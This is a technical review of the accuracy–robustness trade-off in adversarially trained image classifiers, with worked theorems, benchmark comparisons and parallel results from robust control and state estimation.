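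Training the same network both ordinarily and adversarially is a cleaner test. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) does this on ImageNet with three sizes of XCiT, a vision transformer (a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another). With ordinary training, the three networks reached standard accuracies of 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65%. The paper puts the loss from adversarial training at about 10 points, close to the matched ImageNet figure.

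Bunzel counts two robust models that beat their matched baselines in standard accuracy, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget and by 0.39 points on ImageNet. The text of *VanillaBench* mentions a third, ahead by 0.17 points on CIFAR-10. Both CIFAR-10 comparisons use stand-in baselines rather than exact matches. Among the exact matches with the ℓ2 budget, every robust model is at least 0.84 points behind. All three margins are smaller than the 1.2-point disagreement over WideResNet-28-10, so they are weak evidence that robustness didn't reduce these models' standard accuracy.

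Other faults matter less. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ group have a robust accuracy below 2%, so they are barely robust. Their standard accuracy is higher than the average robust model's, so removing them would raise the mean accuracy loss, but by less than 0.2 points. Some figure captions also contradict the tables. One gives a reference accuracy of 93.58% for an ordinary ImageNet model, but the best model in the tables reaches 91.00%. The tables are more reliable, because their highest and lowest CIFAR-10 accuracies agree with RobustBench's own list.

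### The leading scores

*VanillaBench* includes only models on RobustBench, the newest from 2024, and omits some of the best results. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained vision transformers using 50 million generated images. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. The table compares these results with those of the top-ranked CIFAR models on RobustBench as of April 2026.

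| Setting | Source of the result | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | RobustBench, first place | 93.68% | 73.71% | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Wu and colleagues | 97.00% | 86.06% | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | RobustBench, first place | 75.22% | 42.66% | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% | 13.6 |
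| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% | 7.1 |

These losses are much smaller than the averages for the 186 models, though none is zero. The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's sample has a standard accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12%, so the larger model is ahead by 5 points on standard accuracy and 9 on robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues did not train an ordinary transformer of the same design for comparison, so it is unknown how much standard accuracy their models lost to robust training. They also tested only with AutoAttack, and a tailored attack can lower robust accuracy by another two points, as it did for MeanSparse.

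Some models combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one to come closer to the ordinary one's standard accuracy. On CIFAR-100, one such combination has a standard accuracy of 85.21%, but its robust accuracy is 38.72%, about four points below that of the top-ranked model.

Publications from 2026 still treat slightly older models as the best available. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), an October survey, gives 74% as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same top models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as RobustBench. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a November study of how robust models and people categorise images, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues chose four ImageNet models they considered state of the art. The strongest had 79.7% standard accuracy and 62.3% robust accuracy on 1,000 test images,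 well below the results of Wang and colleagues.

### Three claims about the trade-off

Researchers use "trade-off" for three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that existing robust models are, on average, less accurate than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* supports this claim in all four settings and with every baseline, and the mean loss in the exact matches is between 4 and 14 points. Robot learning has a similar gap, according to *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022).

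Among robust models, standard and robust accuracy tend to rise together, so this average does not mean that standard accuracy falls as robustness increases. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ group have a mean standard accuracy of 93.65%, against 87.49% for the whole group, and the pattern is the same in the other three settings. The four models that Reznik and colleagues used also rank in the same order on both measures, from a ResNet-101 with 71.0% standard and 42.2% robust accuracy up to the leader. Better networks can improve both accuracies, and Croce and colleagues note that extra training data does too.

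Another claim is that training with a larger ε lowers standard accuracy when the network and the training method stay the same. Changing ε in a test cannot affect a finished model's accuracy on unaltered images. The XCiT experiment supports the claim, since standard accuracy fell by about 10 points when training went from no adversary to an ε of 4/255.

Strengthening the adversary in other ways can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues kept the perturbation budget fixed and increased the number of PGD steps in the last phase of training from one to three. Standard accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.0%, while accuracy under a twenty-step attack rose from 50.6% to 52.5%.

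Wu and colleagues trained models with TRADES, a loss with separate terms for accuracy and robustness, and raised the weight on robustness from 2 to 6. Standard accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, but robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%. A loss of accuracy caused by a badly chosen setting can therefore be mistaken for one that robustness requires.

Adversarial training with a very small budget can raise standard accuracy. *RobustART* (2021) describes training on ImageNet with an ε of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual budget. This training raised the standard accuracy of transformers and of MLP-Mixers, a simpler patch-based design, but lowered that of convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. At the budgets that benchmarks use, standard accuracy usually falls as ε increases.

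The strongest claim is that no model could have both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy. A list of 186 existing models cannot prove this, because the claim also covers classifiers that nobody has trained yet. But the list can show that earlier models were far from any such limit. On RobustBench, the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues published at a 2018 conference has 87.14% standard accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The current leader, tested with the same perturbation budget, is 6.5 percentage points higher on standard accuracy and 29.7 points higher on robust accuracy.

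Proving the strongest claim for a dataset would require an argument from the data themselves, as with the striped interval, but a single classifier with both accuracies would refute it. The size of the trade-off also matters. A proof that robustness must lower standard accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point would establish a trade-off but leave almost all of the measured loss unexplained.

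## The view that the data force a choice between accuracy and robustness

On this view, robust models lose standard accuracy because no classifier could score highly on both standard accuracy and robustness on the data in question. Zhang and colleagues' striped interval is a contrived example of this conflict. Other researchers have found it in distributions that look more like ordinary statistical data, including pairs of overlapping bell curves.

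### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues defined a distribution in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features is an independent draw from N(ηy, 1), the normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature, x₁, matches the label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches it only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features is far more informative, because averaging shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√10,000 = 0.01 and leaves the mean at 0.03y. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

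An adversary who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the average then has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. A change of the same size can move x₁ only from 1 to 0.94, which does not change its sign.

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.87% | 0.13% |
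| Bayes classifier, which uses every feature | 99.95% | Below 1% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

After the attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. Even someone who knew the whole data distribution would be fooled if they didn't know an attack had taken place.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes. If p is at least ½ and ε is at least 2η, then any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

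δp / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. Each percentage point of standard accuracy above 95% lowers the bound on robust accuracy by 19 points. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

The proof only requires keeping track of two error rates. Call an unaltered input consistent if x₁ matches the label and inconsistent otherwise. Let a be the classifier's error rate on consistent inputs and b its error rate on inconsistent ones.

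1. A share p of inputs are consistent, so the standard error is pa + (1 − p)b. By assumption this is at most δ.
2. The adversary subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves x₁ alone. The weak features now follow the distribution for label −y.
3. Suppose the original input was consistent. The attacked input has x₁ = y and weak features typical of −y, which is exactly what an inconsistent input with label −y looks like. To be right here, the classifier must answer y, and on inconsistent inputs with label −y that answer is an error. Since the two labels are equally common, it is right with probability b.
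4. Suppose the original input was inconsistent. The attacked input looks like a consistent input with label −y, and by the same reasoning the classifier is right with probability a.
5. Accuracy under this attack is therefore pb + (1 − p)a. Robust accuracy cannot be higher, because it allows for every attack within the budget.
6. Multiplying the inequality in step 1 by p/(1 − p) gives pb + p²a/(1 − p) ≤ δp/(1 − p). Since p is at least ½, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so pb + (1 − p)a is at most δp/(1 − p) as well.

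These steps don't depend on how the classifier was built, so the limit applies to a network of any size, even one trained on unlimited data, and to the Bayes classifier.

The theorem depends on the strong feature being imperfect and on the size of the budget relative to the weak features. If the strong feature were perfect (p = 1), it would give 100% on both standard and robust accuracy. At ε = 0.03, half the budget in the example, the averaging classifier has a robust accuracy of 50%. At ε = 0.003, its robust accuracy is 99.65%, almost the same as its standard accuracy.

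Ordinary training does not find the robust classifier here, even with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a linear support vector machine trained this way has more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy when the weak features are slightly more informative (η of at least 4/√d) and p is at most 0.975. Adversarial training of the same machine gives weight only to the strong feature, so both accuracies equal p. Adversarial training drops the weak features because their link to the label, 0.03 in the worked example, is smaller than the perturbation budget of 0.06.

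The distribution may also explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between models. Every highly accurate classifier must use the weak features, so the same shift in those features makes all these classifiers fail, whatever their design or training sample.

### Classes of unequal size

A conflict can arise with a single feature if one class is more common than the other. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) worked out the best possible classifiers for two normally distributed classes. Suppose positive examples follow N(1, 1), negative examples follow N(−1, 1), and 90% of examples are positive.

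A classifier with threshold t labels x positive when x is above t. The best threshold for unaltered data is the point where a positive and a negative example are equally likely. At a point x, the positive curve is e²ˣ times as high as the negative one, and positives are nine times as common, so the best threshold satisfies 9e²ᵗ = 1, which gives t = −(ln 9)/2, or about −1.10.

With ε = 0.5, the adversary moves every positive example 0.5 to the left and every negative one 0.5 to the right. For a threshold classifier, this is equivalent to an ordinary problem with means 0.5 and −0.5. The curves now overlap more, so x is weaker evidence of the label and the difference in class sizes has more effect on the best threshold. The ratio of the curves is eˣ instead of e²ˣ, and the best threshold moves to −ln 9, or about −2.20.

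| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Unaltered negatives recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold −1.10, best for standard accuracy | 93.0% | 87.8% | 46.1% |
| Threshold −2.20, best for robust accuracy | 91.1% | 90.1% | 11.6% |
| Always "positive" | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

The standard accuracy of the first classifier, for example, is 0.9 × 98.2% + 0.1 × 46.1%, where 98.2% is the share of positives above −1.10. Standard and robust accuracy each have a unique optimal threshold, so no classifier has the best of both.

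The gain in robustness is less impressive than it looks, because the robust classifier beats one that always gives the same answer by only 0.1 percentage points of robust accuracy. It does so by misclassifying most of the rare class. If the rare class is a disease or a malicious file, few people would want that classifier, even though it is optimal by the usual definition.

When the classes are equally common, both thresholds are 0 and the conflict disappears. The same classifier then has the highest possible standard accuracy, 84.1%, and the highest possible robust accuracy, 69.1%. An adversary can still lower its accuracy by 15 points, which is the boundary error.

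These limits apply to every classifier, including those that cut the line into many intervals. Dobriban and colleagues proved this by replacing an arbitrary classifier with a threshold that is at least as good on both measures. A positive example counts as a robust error if it lies within ε of the region where the classifier predicts "negative", so the robust error depends on how much probability that region gains when it widens by ε. Among all regions that contain a given share of a normal distribution, a half-line gains the least. The proof therefore replaces the "negative" region with a half-line that contains the same share of positives, and treats the "positive" region in the same way. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, the two half-lines leave no gap. If they overlap, trimming them to meet at one point does not increase the errors.

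The same formula holds for many features and an ℓ2 adversary if every feature has the same variance and the features are independent within each class. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares the two optimal classifiers, which differ only in how much weight they give the class sizes relative to the evidence in x.

Accuracy and robustness can conflict in a Gaussian problem even when the classes are equal in size. Against an ℓ∞ adversary, the best robust linear classifier subtracts ε from the size of each feature's mean and gives zero weight to any feature whose mean is smaller than ε. If two features have means of ±1 and ±0.1 and ε is 0.2, it ignores the second, which the Bayes classifier uses. The weak features of Tsipras and colleagues get zero weight for the same reason.

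Adding a third class can also bring the conflict back. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with classes centred at −μ, 0 and μ, where the most robust classifier never predicts the middle class. With μ = 1, ε = 0.5 and three equally common classes, the Bayes classifier predicts the middle class between −0.5 and 0.5, and has 58.9% standard and 33.3% robust accuracy. Every input in that interval is within 0.5 of its edge, so an attack can change every correct prediction of the middle class. A classifier that never predicts the middle class and splits the line at 0 has 56.1% standard and 46.1% robust accuracy.

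### The exact curve for linear regression

In regression, the model predicts a number, and squared error replaces the error rate. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculated exactly how much standard performance the model loses for each gain in robustness. They assumed that y = x·θ₀ + noise, where the features of x are independent standard normal variables and θ₀ is the vector of true coefficients.

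A linear predictor with coefficients θ makes an error of y − x·θ. An adversary who can move x by an ℓ2 distance of ε increases the error most by moving it along θ, in whichever direction makes the error larger. The worst-case error is |y − x·θ| + ε‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the coefficients. Large coefficients therefore help the adversary, even when they are the true coefficients.

Javanmard and colleagues proved that every best compromise multiplies all the true coefficients by one number c between 0 and 1. Suppose the true coefficients have a mean square of 1 and the noise variance equals the number of features. With both risks divided by the number of features, they are:

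standard risk S = 1 + (1 − c)²

adversarial risk = S + ε²c² + 2√(2/π) · εc√S

The last term comes from squaring the sum of two parts, and √(2/π), about 0.80, is the average size of a standard normal variable. For ε = 0.5:

| True coefficients multiplied by | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

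The last row is the most robust linear predictor, which lowers adversarial risk by 14% but raises standard risk by 23%. Shrinking the coefficients by a quarter achieves nearly four-fifths of that reduction in adversarial risk while raising standard risk by only 6%. Standard risk is flat near its minimum, so a small move away from the minimum raises it very little but immediately lowers adversarial risk.

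More data does not remove the trade-off, because adversarial training converges to this curve as the number of training examples per feature grows, and no linear predictor can do better. The exact curve applies only to linear predictors, but the conflict extends to all predictors, because the true linear function is the only one with the lowest standard risk, and its shrunken version has a lower adversarial risk.

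At moderate budgets, accuracy and robustness conflict only when y is noisy. If y is exactly x·θ₀, the true coefficients have a standard risk of 0 and an adversarial risk of ε². For any ε below √(2/π), the formula gives a higher adversarial risk for every smaller c, so the true coefficients are best on both measures. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) extends the analysis to other norms and to correlated features, and likewise distinguishes cases where robustness does not reduce accuracy from cases where a trade-off may be unavoidable.

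### Unequal variances and linear transformers

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026), Kumano found a conflict between accuracy and robustness in a more modern kind of model, a simplified transformer whose attention layers omit the softmax step. The model learns in context. Its input contains labelled examples of a new task followed by one unlabelled query, and it predicts the query's label without any change to its weights. During training it sees many such tasks, and the adversary perturbs only the query.

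Every task has two equally common Gaussian classes with opposite means. The tasks differ only by a random rotation of the axes. Along suitably chosen axes, the features are uncorrelated, and axis i has class means ±μᵢ and variance λᵢ. Let r be the number of distinct variances among the axes where μᵢ is not zero.

Kumano's theorem concerns a model with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples in its input. It assumes at least r layers, a suitable loss such as the logistic loss, and an ℓ2 budget smaller than the distance from the origin to either class mean. If the budget is above zero and r is at least 2, the adversarially trained model has lower standard accuracy than the Bayes classifier, and more data cannot reduce this gap. If r = 1, the gap is zero.

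The proof compares two sets of weights. With unlimited examples, both the ordinary and the adversarially trained model act as linear classifiers:

ordinary weight on axis i: μᵢ / λᵢ

adversarially trained weight on axis i: μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ)

Here τ is a positive number that grows with the budget. If all the relevant variances are equal, adding τ scales every weight by the same factor, which leaves the decision boundary unchanged. If they differ, adding τ changes the ratios between the weights and tilts the boundary away from the best position for unaltered data.

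An example with two axes shows the effect. The first axis has means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has means of ±0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Both axes separate the classes equally well, since the means on each are two standard deviations from zero. The ordinary classifier gives the second axis five times as much weight as the first, because its values are smaller but more consistent. For an ℓ2 budget of 1, τ is about 0.86, and the robust classifier gives the second axis only 0.4 times as much weight as the first.

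| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 99.8% | 21.9% |
| Robust weights | 98.5% | 86.0% |

Both classes are equally common here, so this conflict is separate from the one caused by class sizes. The two-class example of Dobriban and colleagues has no conflict when the classes are equally common, because all its variances are the same and so r = 1. Curved boundaries would not remove the conflict. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves that a linear classifier has the best possible robust accuracy for two Gaussian classes with a shared pattern of variances and correlations, whatever the class sizes.

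Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on image tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. These experiments used limited data, so they cannot show whether the losses in standard accuracy are the permanent kind the theorem describes.

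### From constructed distributions to real data

These theorems show that some distributions force a choice between standard and robust accuracy, so enough data or a large enough network will not always give both. But a theorem about one distribution may not hold for photographs, so each mechanism has to be checked separately there.

Unequal class sizes cannot explain the losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because every class in those datasets has the same number of images. Unequal sizes could matter in medicine or security, where the class of interest is often rare.

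The weak-feature mechanism is a better candidate for images, whose thousands of pixels each carry a little information. Tsipras and colleagues looked for it in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with a very weak link to the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain strength. When they trained ordinary classifiers on only the most informative pixels and then added weaker ones, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell, as the theory predicts. Their results table must contain an error, since it gives the adversarially trained classifier a higher robust accuracy (74.65%) than standard accuracy (70.05%) on test images. One would also expect this trade-off in any linear classifier, and it may not hold for deep networks. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) later looked for similar patterns in photographs.

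The theorems also differ from real data because they use constructed classes that overlap or lie very close together. If examples of different classes were always more than 2ε apart, some classifier would have perfect standard and robust accuracy, so whether real image datasets force a trade-off depends on the distances between their classes.

The conflict is also limited when the perturbation budget ε is small. For two-class problems where the classifier can take very complex shapes, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that the Hausdorff distance between the robust classifier and the Bayes classifier is at most of order ε or √ε, depending on how regular the Bayes classifier is. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between a point of one set and the nearest point of the other. The result holds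 for any norm.

The 90:10 example fits this pattern. The best threshold moves by 1.10 when ε = 0.5, but by less than 0.06 when ε = 0.05, and at that smaller ε standard accuracy falls by only about 0.01 percentage points. Such a bound describes what happens as ε shrinks for a fixed distribution. Its constants depend on the distribution, so it does not show whether 8/255 is small for CIFAR-10.

People seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly, which is an obvious objection to this view. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for a benchmark, current models may still depend on brittle features and lose accuracy when robust training removes them. The second reply may well be right, and it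 would fit their finding that robust training lowers standard accuracy once the training set is large. But in making it they give up the claim that the data force the choice, and attribute the loss to what current models learn from the data.

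## The same conflict in control and state estimation

Nobody can write down the distribution that photographs come from, so it is hard to calculate how much standard accuracy a robust image classifier must lose. Control engineers often have equations for the system they want to control, and can calculate exactly how much performance they must give up for robustness. They had already found the conflict between the two in the 1970s.

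### Feedback control and its cost

A feedback controller measures a system again and again and corrects it each time, as a car's cruise control does with speed. The state, x, is the list of numbers that describe the system at one moment. The input, u, is what the controller can change, and the disturbance, w, is everything else that moves the state, such as wind. The simplest case has a single number as its state:

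next x = x + u + w

Suppose the target is x = 0. A quadratic loss adds x² + u² at every step, so it penalizes both large deviations x and large corrections u. A linear controller sets u = −kx, where k is the feedback gain. A higher gain removes deviations sooner but requires larger corrections.

If w is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, the next state is (1 − k)x + w. In the long run the variance of the state, V, satisfies V = (1 − k)²V + 1, which gives V = 1/(k(2 − k)). Each step costs (1 + k²)x², so the nominal cost, meaning the average cost under ordinary noise with no adversary, is

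(1 + k²) / (k(2 − k))

It is lowest at k = 0.618, where it equals 1.618. Engineers call this design the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR.

### Optimal controllers with no safety margin

Most controllers cannot measure the whole state. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller therefore combines a linear-quadratic regulator with a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by correcting a prediction with each noisy measurement. *Control System Design*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, notes that engineers used the method for spacecraft and aircraft, where good models are often available. Without the filter, the regulator has a comfortable safety margin. In continuous time, the system stays stable if the strength of the regulator's corrections falls by less than half or grows without limit.

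Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margin remains once the filter is included. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none." The proof is an example with two state variables. Let m be the true strength of the actuator divided by the strength that the designer assumed. The system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

Here σ is the intensity of the noise that drives the system, and q is the weight on the state in the cost. With σ = q = 1, both d and f are 4.24, and an actuator 5.6% stronger than expected makes the system unstable. With σ = q = 10,000, an actuator only 0.01% stronger than expected does so. Both controllers are optimal for average noise, so optimality doesn't guarantee a good margin, though many LQG controllers have one.

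Worst-case design, known as H∞ control, was one answer. Any disturbance is a mixture of frequencies, from a constant push to one that reverses at every step. *A Frequency Domain Approach to Bounding Riccati Equation Perturbations* (2026) defines the H2 norm as the square root of the average squared response over all frequencies. The LQR minimises this norm, while H∞ control minimises the H∞ norm, which is the largest response at any frequency. Minimising the H∞ norm amounts to treating the disturbance as an adversary with limited energy, as *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (2026) explains.

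In the one-number system, a constant push of size 1 makes the state settle at 1/k, and the cost per step is (1 + k²)/k², which is 3.62 for the LQR. When the push reverses at every step, the LQR's cost is only 0.72. Its average over all frequencies is the nominal cost, 1.62. The H∞ controller uses k = 1 and cancels the whole deviation at once, which makes the cost 2 at every frequency. It lowers the peak cost from 3.62 to 2 but raises the nominal cost by 24%. Engineers often find H∞ designs too cautious because of this kind of increase in nominal cost.

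### Putting a price on the adversary

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, looked for designs between these extremes. They borrowed the idea of adversarial training from machine learning and gave the disturbance two parts, random noise w and a chosen push δ. The adversary knows the state and the noise up to the present step, but not future noise. Three costs follow:

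- The nominal cost has noise but no adversary.
- The robust cost has an adversary but no noise. The average squared push may be at most ε.
- The adversarial cost has both. It is the worst-case cost under the same limit, averaged over the noise.

The adversarial cost is the counterpart of a classifier's robust risk. To minimise it, Lee and colleagues replaced the limit on the adversary with a penalty, subtracting γ²δ² from the cost at each step. When γ is high, the adversary gains little from perturbations and the controller approaches the LQR. Lowering γ allows larger perturbations, and below a certain value no controller can keep the cost finite. A search over γ then finds the value at which the adversary's perturbations exactly reach the limit ε.

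For the one-number system the calculation takes five steps:

1. Suppose that starting from x leads to a future cost of Px², apart from a constant.
2. Let z be the point where the state would land without a push. The adversary maximises P(z + δ)² − γ²δ², and the best push is δ = Pz/(γ² − P). This requires P to be smaller than γ².
3. The push raises the future cost from Pz² to Mz², where M = γ²P/(γ² − P).
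4. The controller minimises u² + M(x + u)², which gives a gain of k = M/(1 + M).
5. The total cost from x must again be Px², so P = 1 + M/(1 + M).

The last line is a modified Riccati equation. The ordinary Riccati equation, which gives the LQR, has P on the right in place of M. Here the modified version simplifies to P² − P = γ²/(γ² − 1), with k = P − 1. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, had already solved the general case in which the controller observes the full state. The same steps work in that case, with matrices in place of numbers.

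At γ² = 4, P is 1.758 and the gain is 0.758. The adversary pushes the state 78% further in the direction it was already going. In the table, the squared worst-case gain is the cost per step under the worst disturbance whose average squared size is 1.

| Price on the adversary, γ² | Feedback gain k | Nominal cost | Squared worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary (LQR) | 0.618 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
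| 4 | 0.758 | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| 2.5 | 0.884 | 1.81 | 2.28 |
| Limit of 2 (H∞) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Further down the table, the same reduction in worst-case gain raises the nominal cost more. Going from the first row to the second lowers the worst-case gain by 24% and raises the nominal cost by 3.4%. Going from the third row to the last lowers the gain by only 12% and raises the nominal cost by 11%.

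The benefit is smaller when noise and an adversary act together. An adversary facing the second controller at γ² = 4 has an average squared push of about 0.76. With pushes of that average size, it can raise the cost to 6.16 against this controller and 6.49 against the LQR, so the robust design's cost under attack is about 5% lower.

### Why good control makes robustness cheap

The extra nominal cost of a robust gain k is exactly the variance of the state, times the squared difference between k and the LQR gain, times a constant, which is 2.618 here. For γ² = 4 this gives 1.06 × 0.0197 × 2.618 = 0.055, which agrees with the table.

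Because the difference is squared, a small increase in robustness raises the nominal cost very little. At γ² = 20, the worst-case gain is 5% lower than the LQR's, and the nominal cost is only 0.1% higher. Javanmard and colleagues' regression curve also starts out flat.

For systems with many state variables, Lee and colleagues bounded the extra nominal cost from both sides. Leaving out factors that depend on other properties of the system, the bounds are:

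upper bound: σ² / (γ⁴ν)

lower bound: σ²η² / γ⁴

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and γ must be large enough for the bounds to apply. The number ν is the smallest singular value of the controllability gramian. This matrix measures how strongly the inputs can move the state in each direction over several steps, so ν describes the direction that is hardest to control. The number η describes how far disturbances can drive the system while the LQR is running.

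If the inputs can move the state easily in every direction, the LQR removes disturbances quickly and an adversary's pushes accumulate little, so a small change in gain is enough protection. If some direction is hard to control, pushes in that direction accumulate, and a controller designed to counter them uses a lot of effort even when there is no adversary.

For example, halving the strength of the input in the one-number system changes the equation to next x = x + 0.5u + w + δ. At γ² = 10, the robust design raises the nominal cost by 0.4% in the original system (from 1.618 to 1.625) and by 6.6% in the system with the weaker input (from 2.56 to 2.73). The lowest workable γ² also rises from 2 to 5, which rules out all three robust designs in the table.

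Lee and colleagues saw the same trend in simulations of a system with a position and a velocity, in which the input acts only on the velocity. They varied how much the velocity moves the position at each step. The gap between the nominal and adversarial costs was larger when this effect was weaker.

### Estimating a state that is hard to see

State estimation has a matching result, with observability in place of controllability. A system is easy to observe if every difference in its state clearly changes the measurements. Suppose a sensor's reading is a tenth of the true position. When the noise is small, the estimator has to multiply the reading by about ten, which also multiplies any tampering, so a false change of 0.05 in the reading moves the estimate by about 0.5.

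Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, turned this into a bound. Let L be the matrix that converts measurements y into an estimate of the state x, and let the adversary change the measurements by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε. The attack then raises the mean squared error by

2ε · E‖Lᵀ(x − Ly)‖ + ε²λ

where λ lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of LᵀL. Larger entries in L generally mean more damage, and poor observability forces an accurate estimator to use large entries.

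That bound measures how much an attack hurts a given estimator. Lee and colleagues also bounded the ordinary accuracy that a robust estimator gives up, though less completely than they did for control. They treated two special cases, one in which the adversary cannot alter the measurements and one in which the state and the measurement are each a single number. In the first case, the lower bound becomes negative for large γ, so it is uninformative. In a simulation of the second, the lower bound followed the true loss closely, while the upper bound was several orders of magnitude too high. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying which systems will have a severe trade-off than for estimating how much accuracy they will lose.

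Another simulation used a cart that balances a pole while a camera watches one point on the pole. A lower point gives less information about the pole's angle, and the trade-off became more severe as the point moved down. A further test ran the controllers, which were designed using a linear approximation, on the full nonlinear system. The robust controller had a clearly lower cost than the LQG controller for all three camera points, and did about as well as an existing design that mixes H2 and H∞ goals. These runs had random noise but no adversary, and the robust controller did better than LQG because the linear model was slightly wrong.

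### When the noise is not what the designer expected

In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) studied a vehicle that estimates its position from camera images. The designer learns the size of the camera's errors from training data, but rain or tampering may make them larger. Robustness here means that the estimate does not get much worse when the errors change, not that it withstands an adversary who picks the worst perturbation for each image.

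Their filter corrects each prediction by adding a fraction K of the gap between the measurement and the prediction. With a higher K, the estimate depends more on the camera's measurement. In one example system, the next x is 0.9x + w, the camera measures x + v, and the designer expects the noise terms w and v to each have variance 1.

| Filter gain K | Mean squared error, camera noise variance 1 | Mean squared error, camera noise variance 5 |
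|---|---|---|
| 0.597 (Kalman filter) | 0.60 | 2.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 1.64 |
| 0 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

The Kalman filter is the most accurate under the expected noise, but the filter with K = 0.4 is more accurate once the camera's variance exceeds about 1.74. A filter with K = 0 is perfectly robust because it ignores the camera, much as a classifier that always gives the same answer is robust. Al Makdah and colleagues proved that, for linear filters of this kind between the Kalman filter and K = 0, any reduction in sensitivity to the noise level raises the error under the expected noise.

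In a driving simulation, the designer expected a noise variance of 0.1, but the true value was 2.5. The controller followed the planned path better with the robust filter than with the Kalman filter, although it followed it better with the Kalman filter when conditions were as expected. Another test used error distributions from a driving simulator in clear and rainy weather, where the errors did not follow a bell curve. The most accurate of the six filters tested was again the most sensitive.

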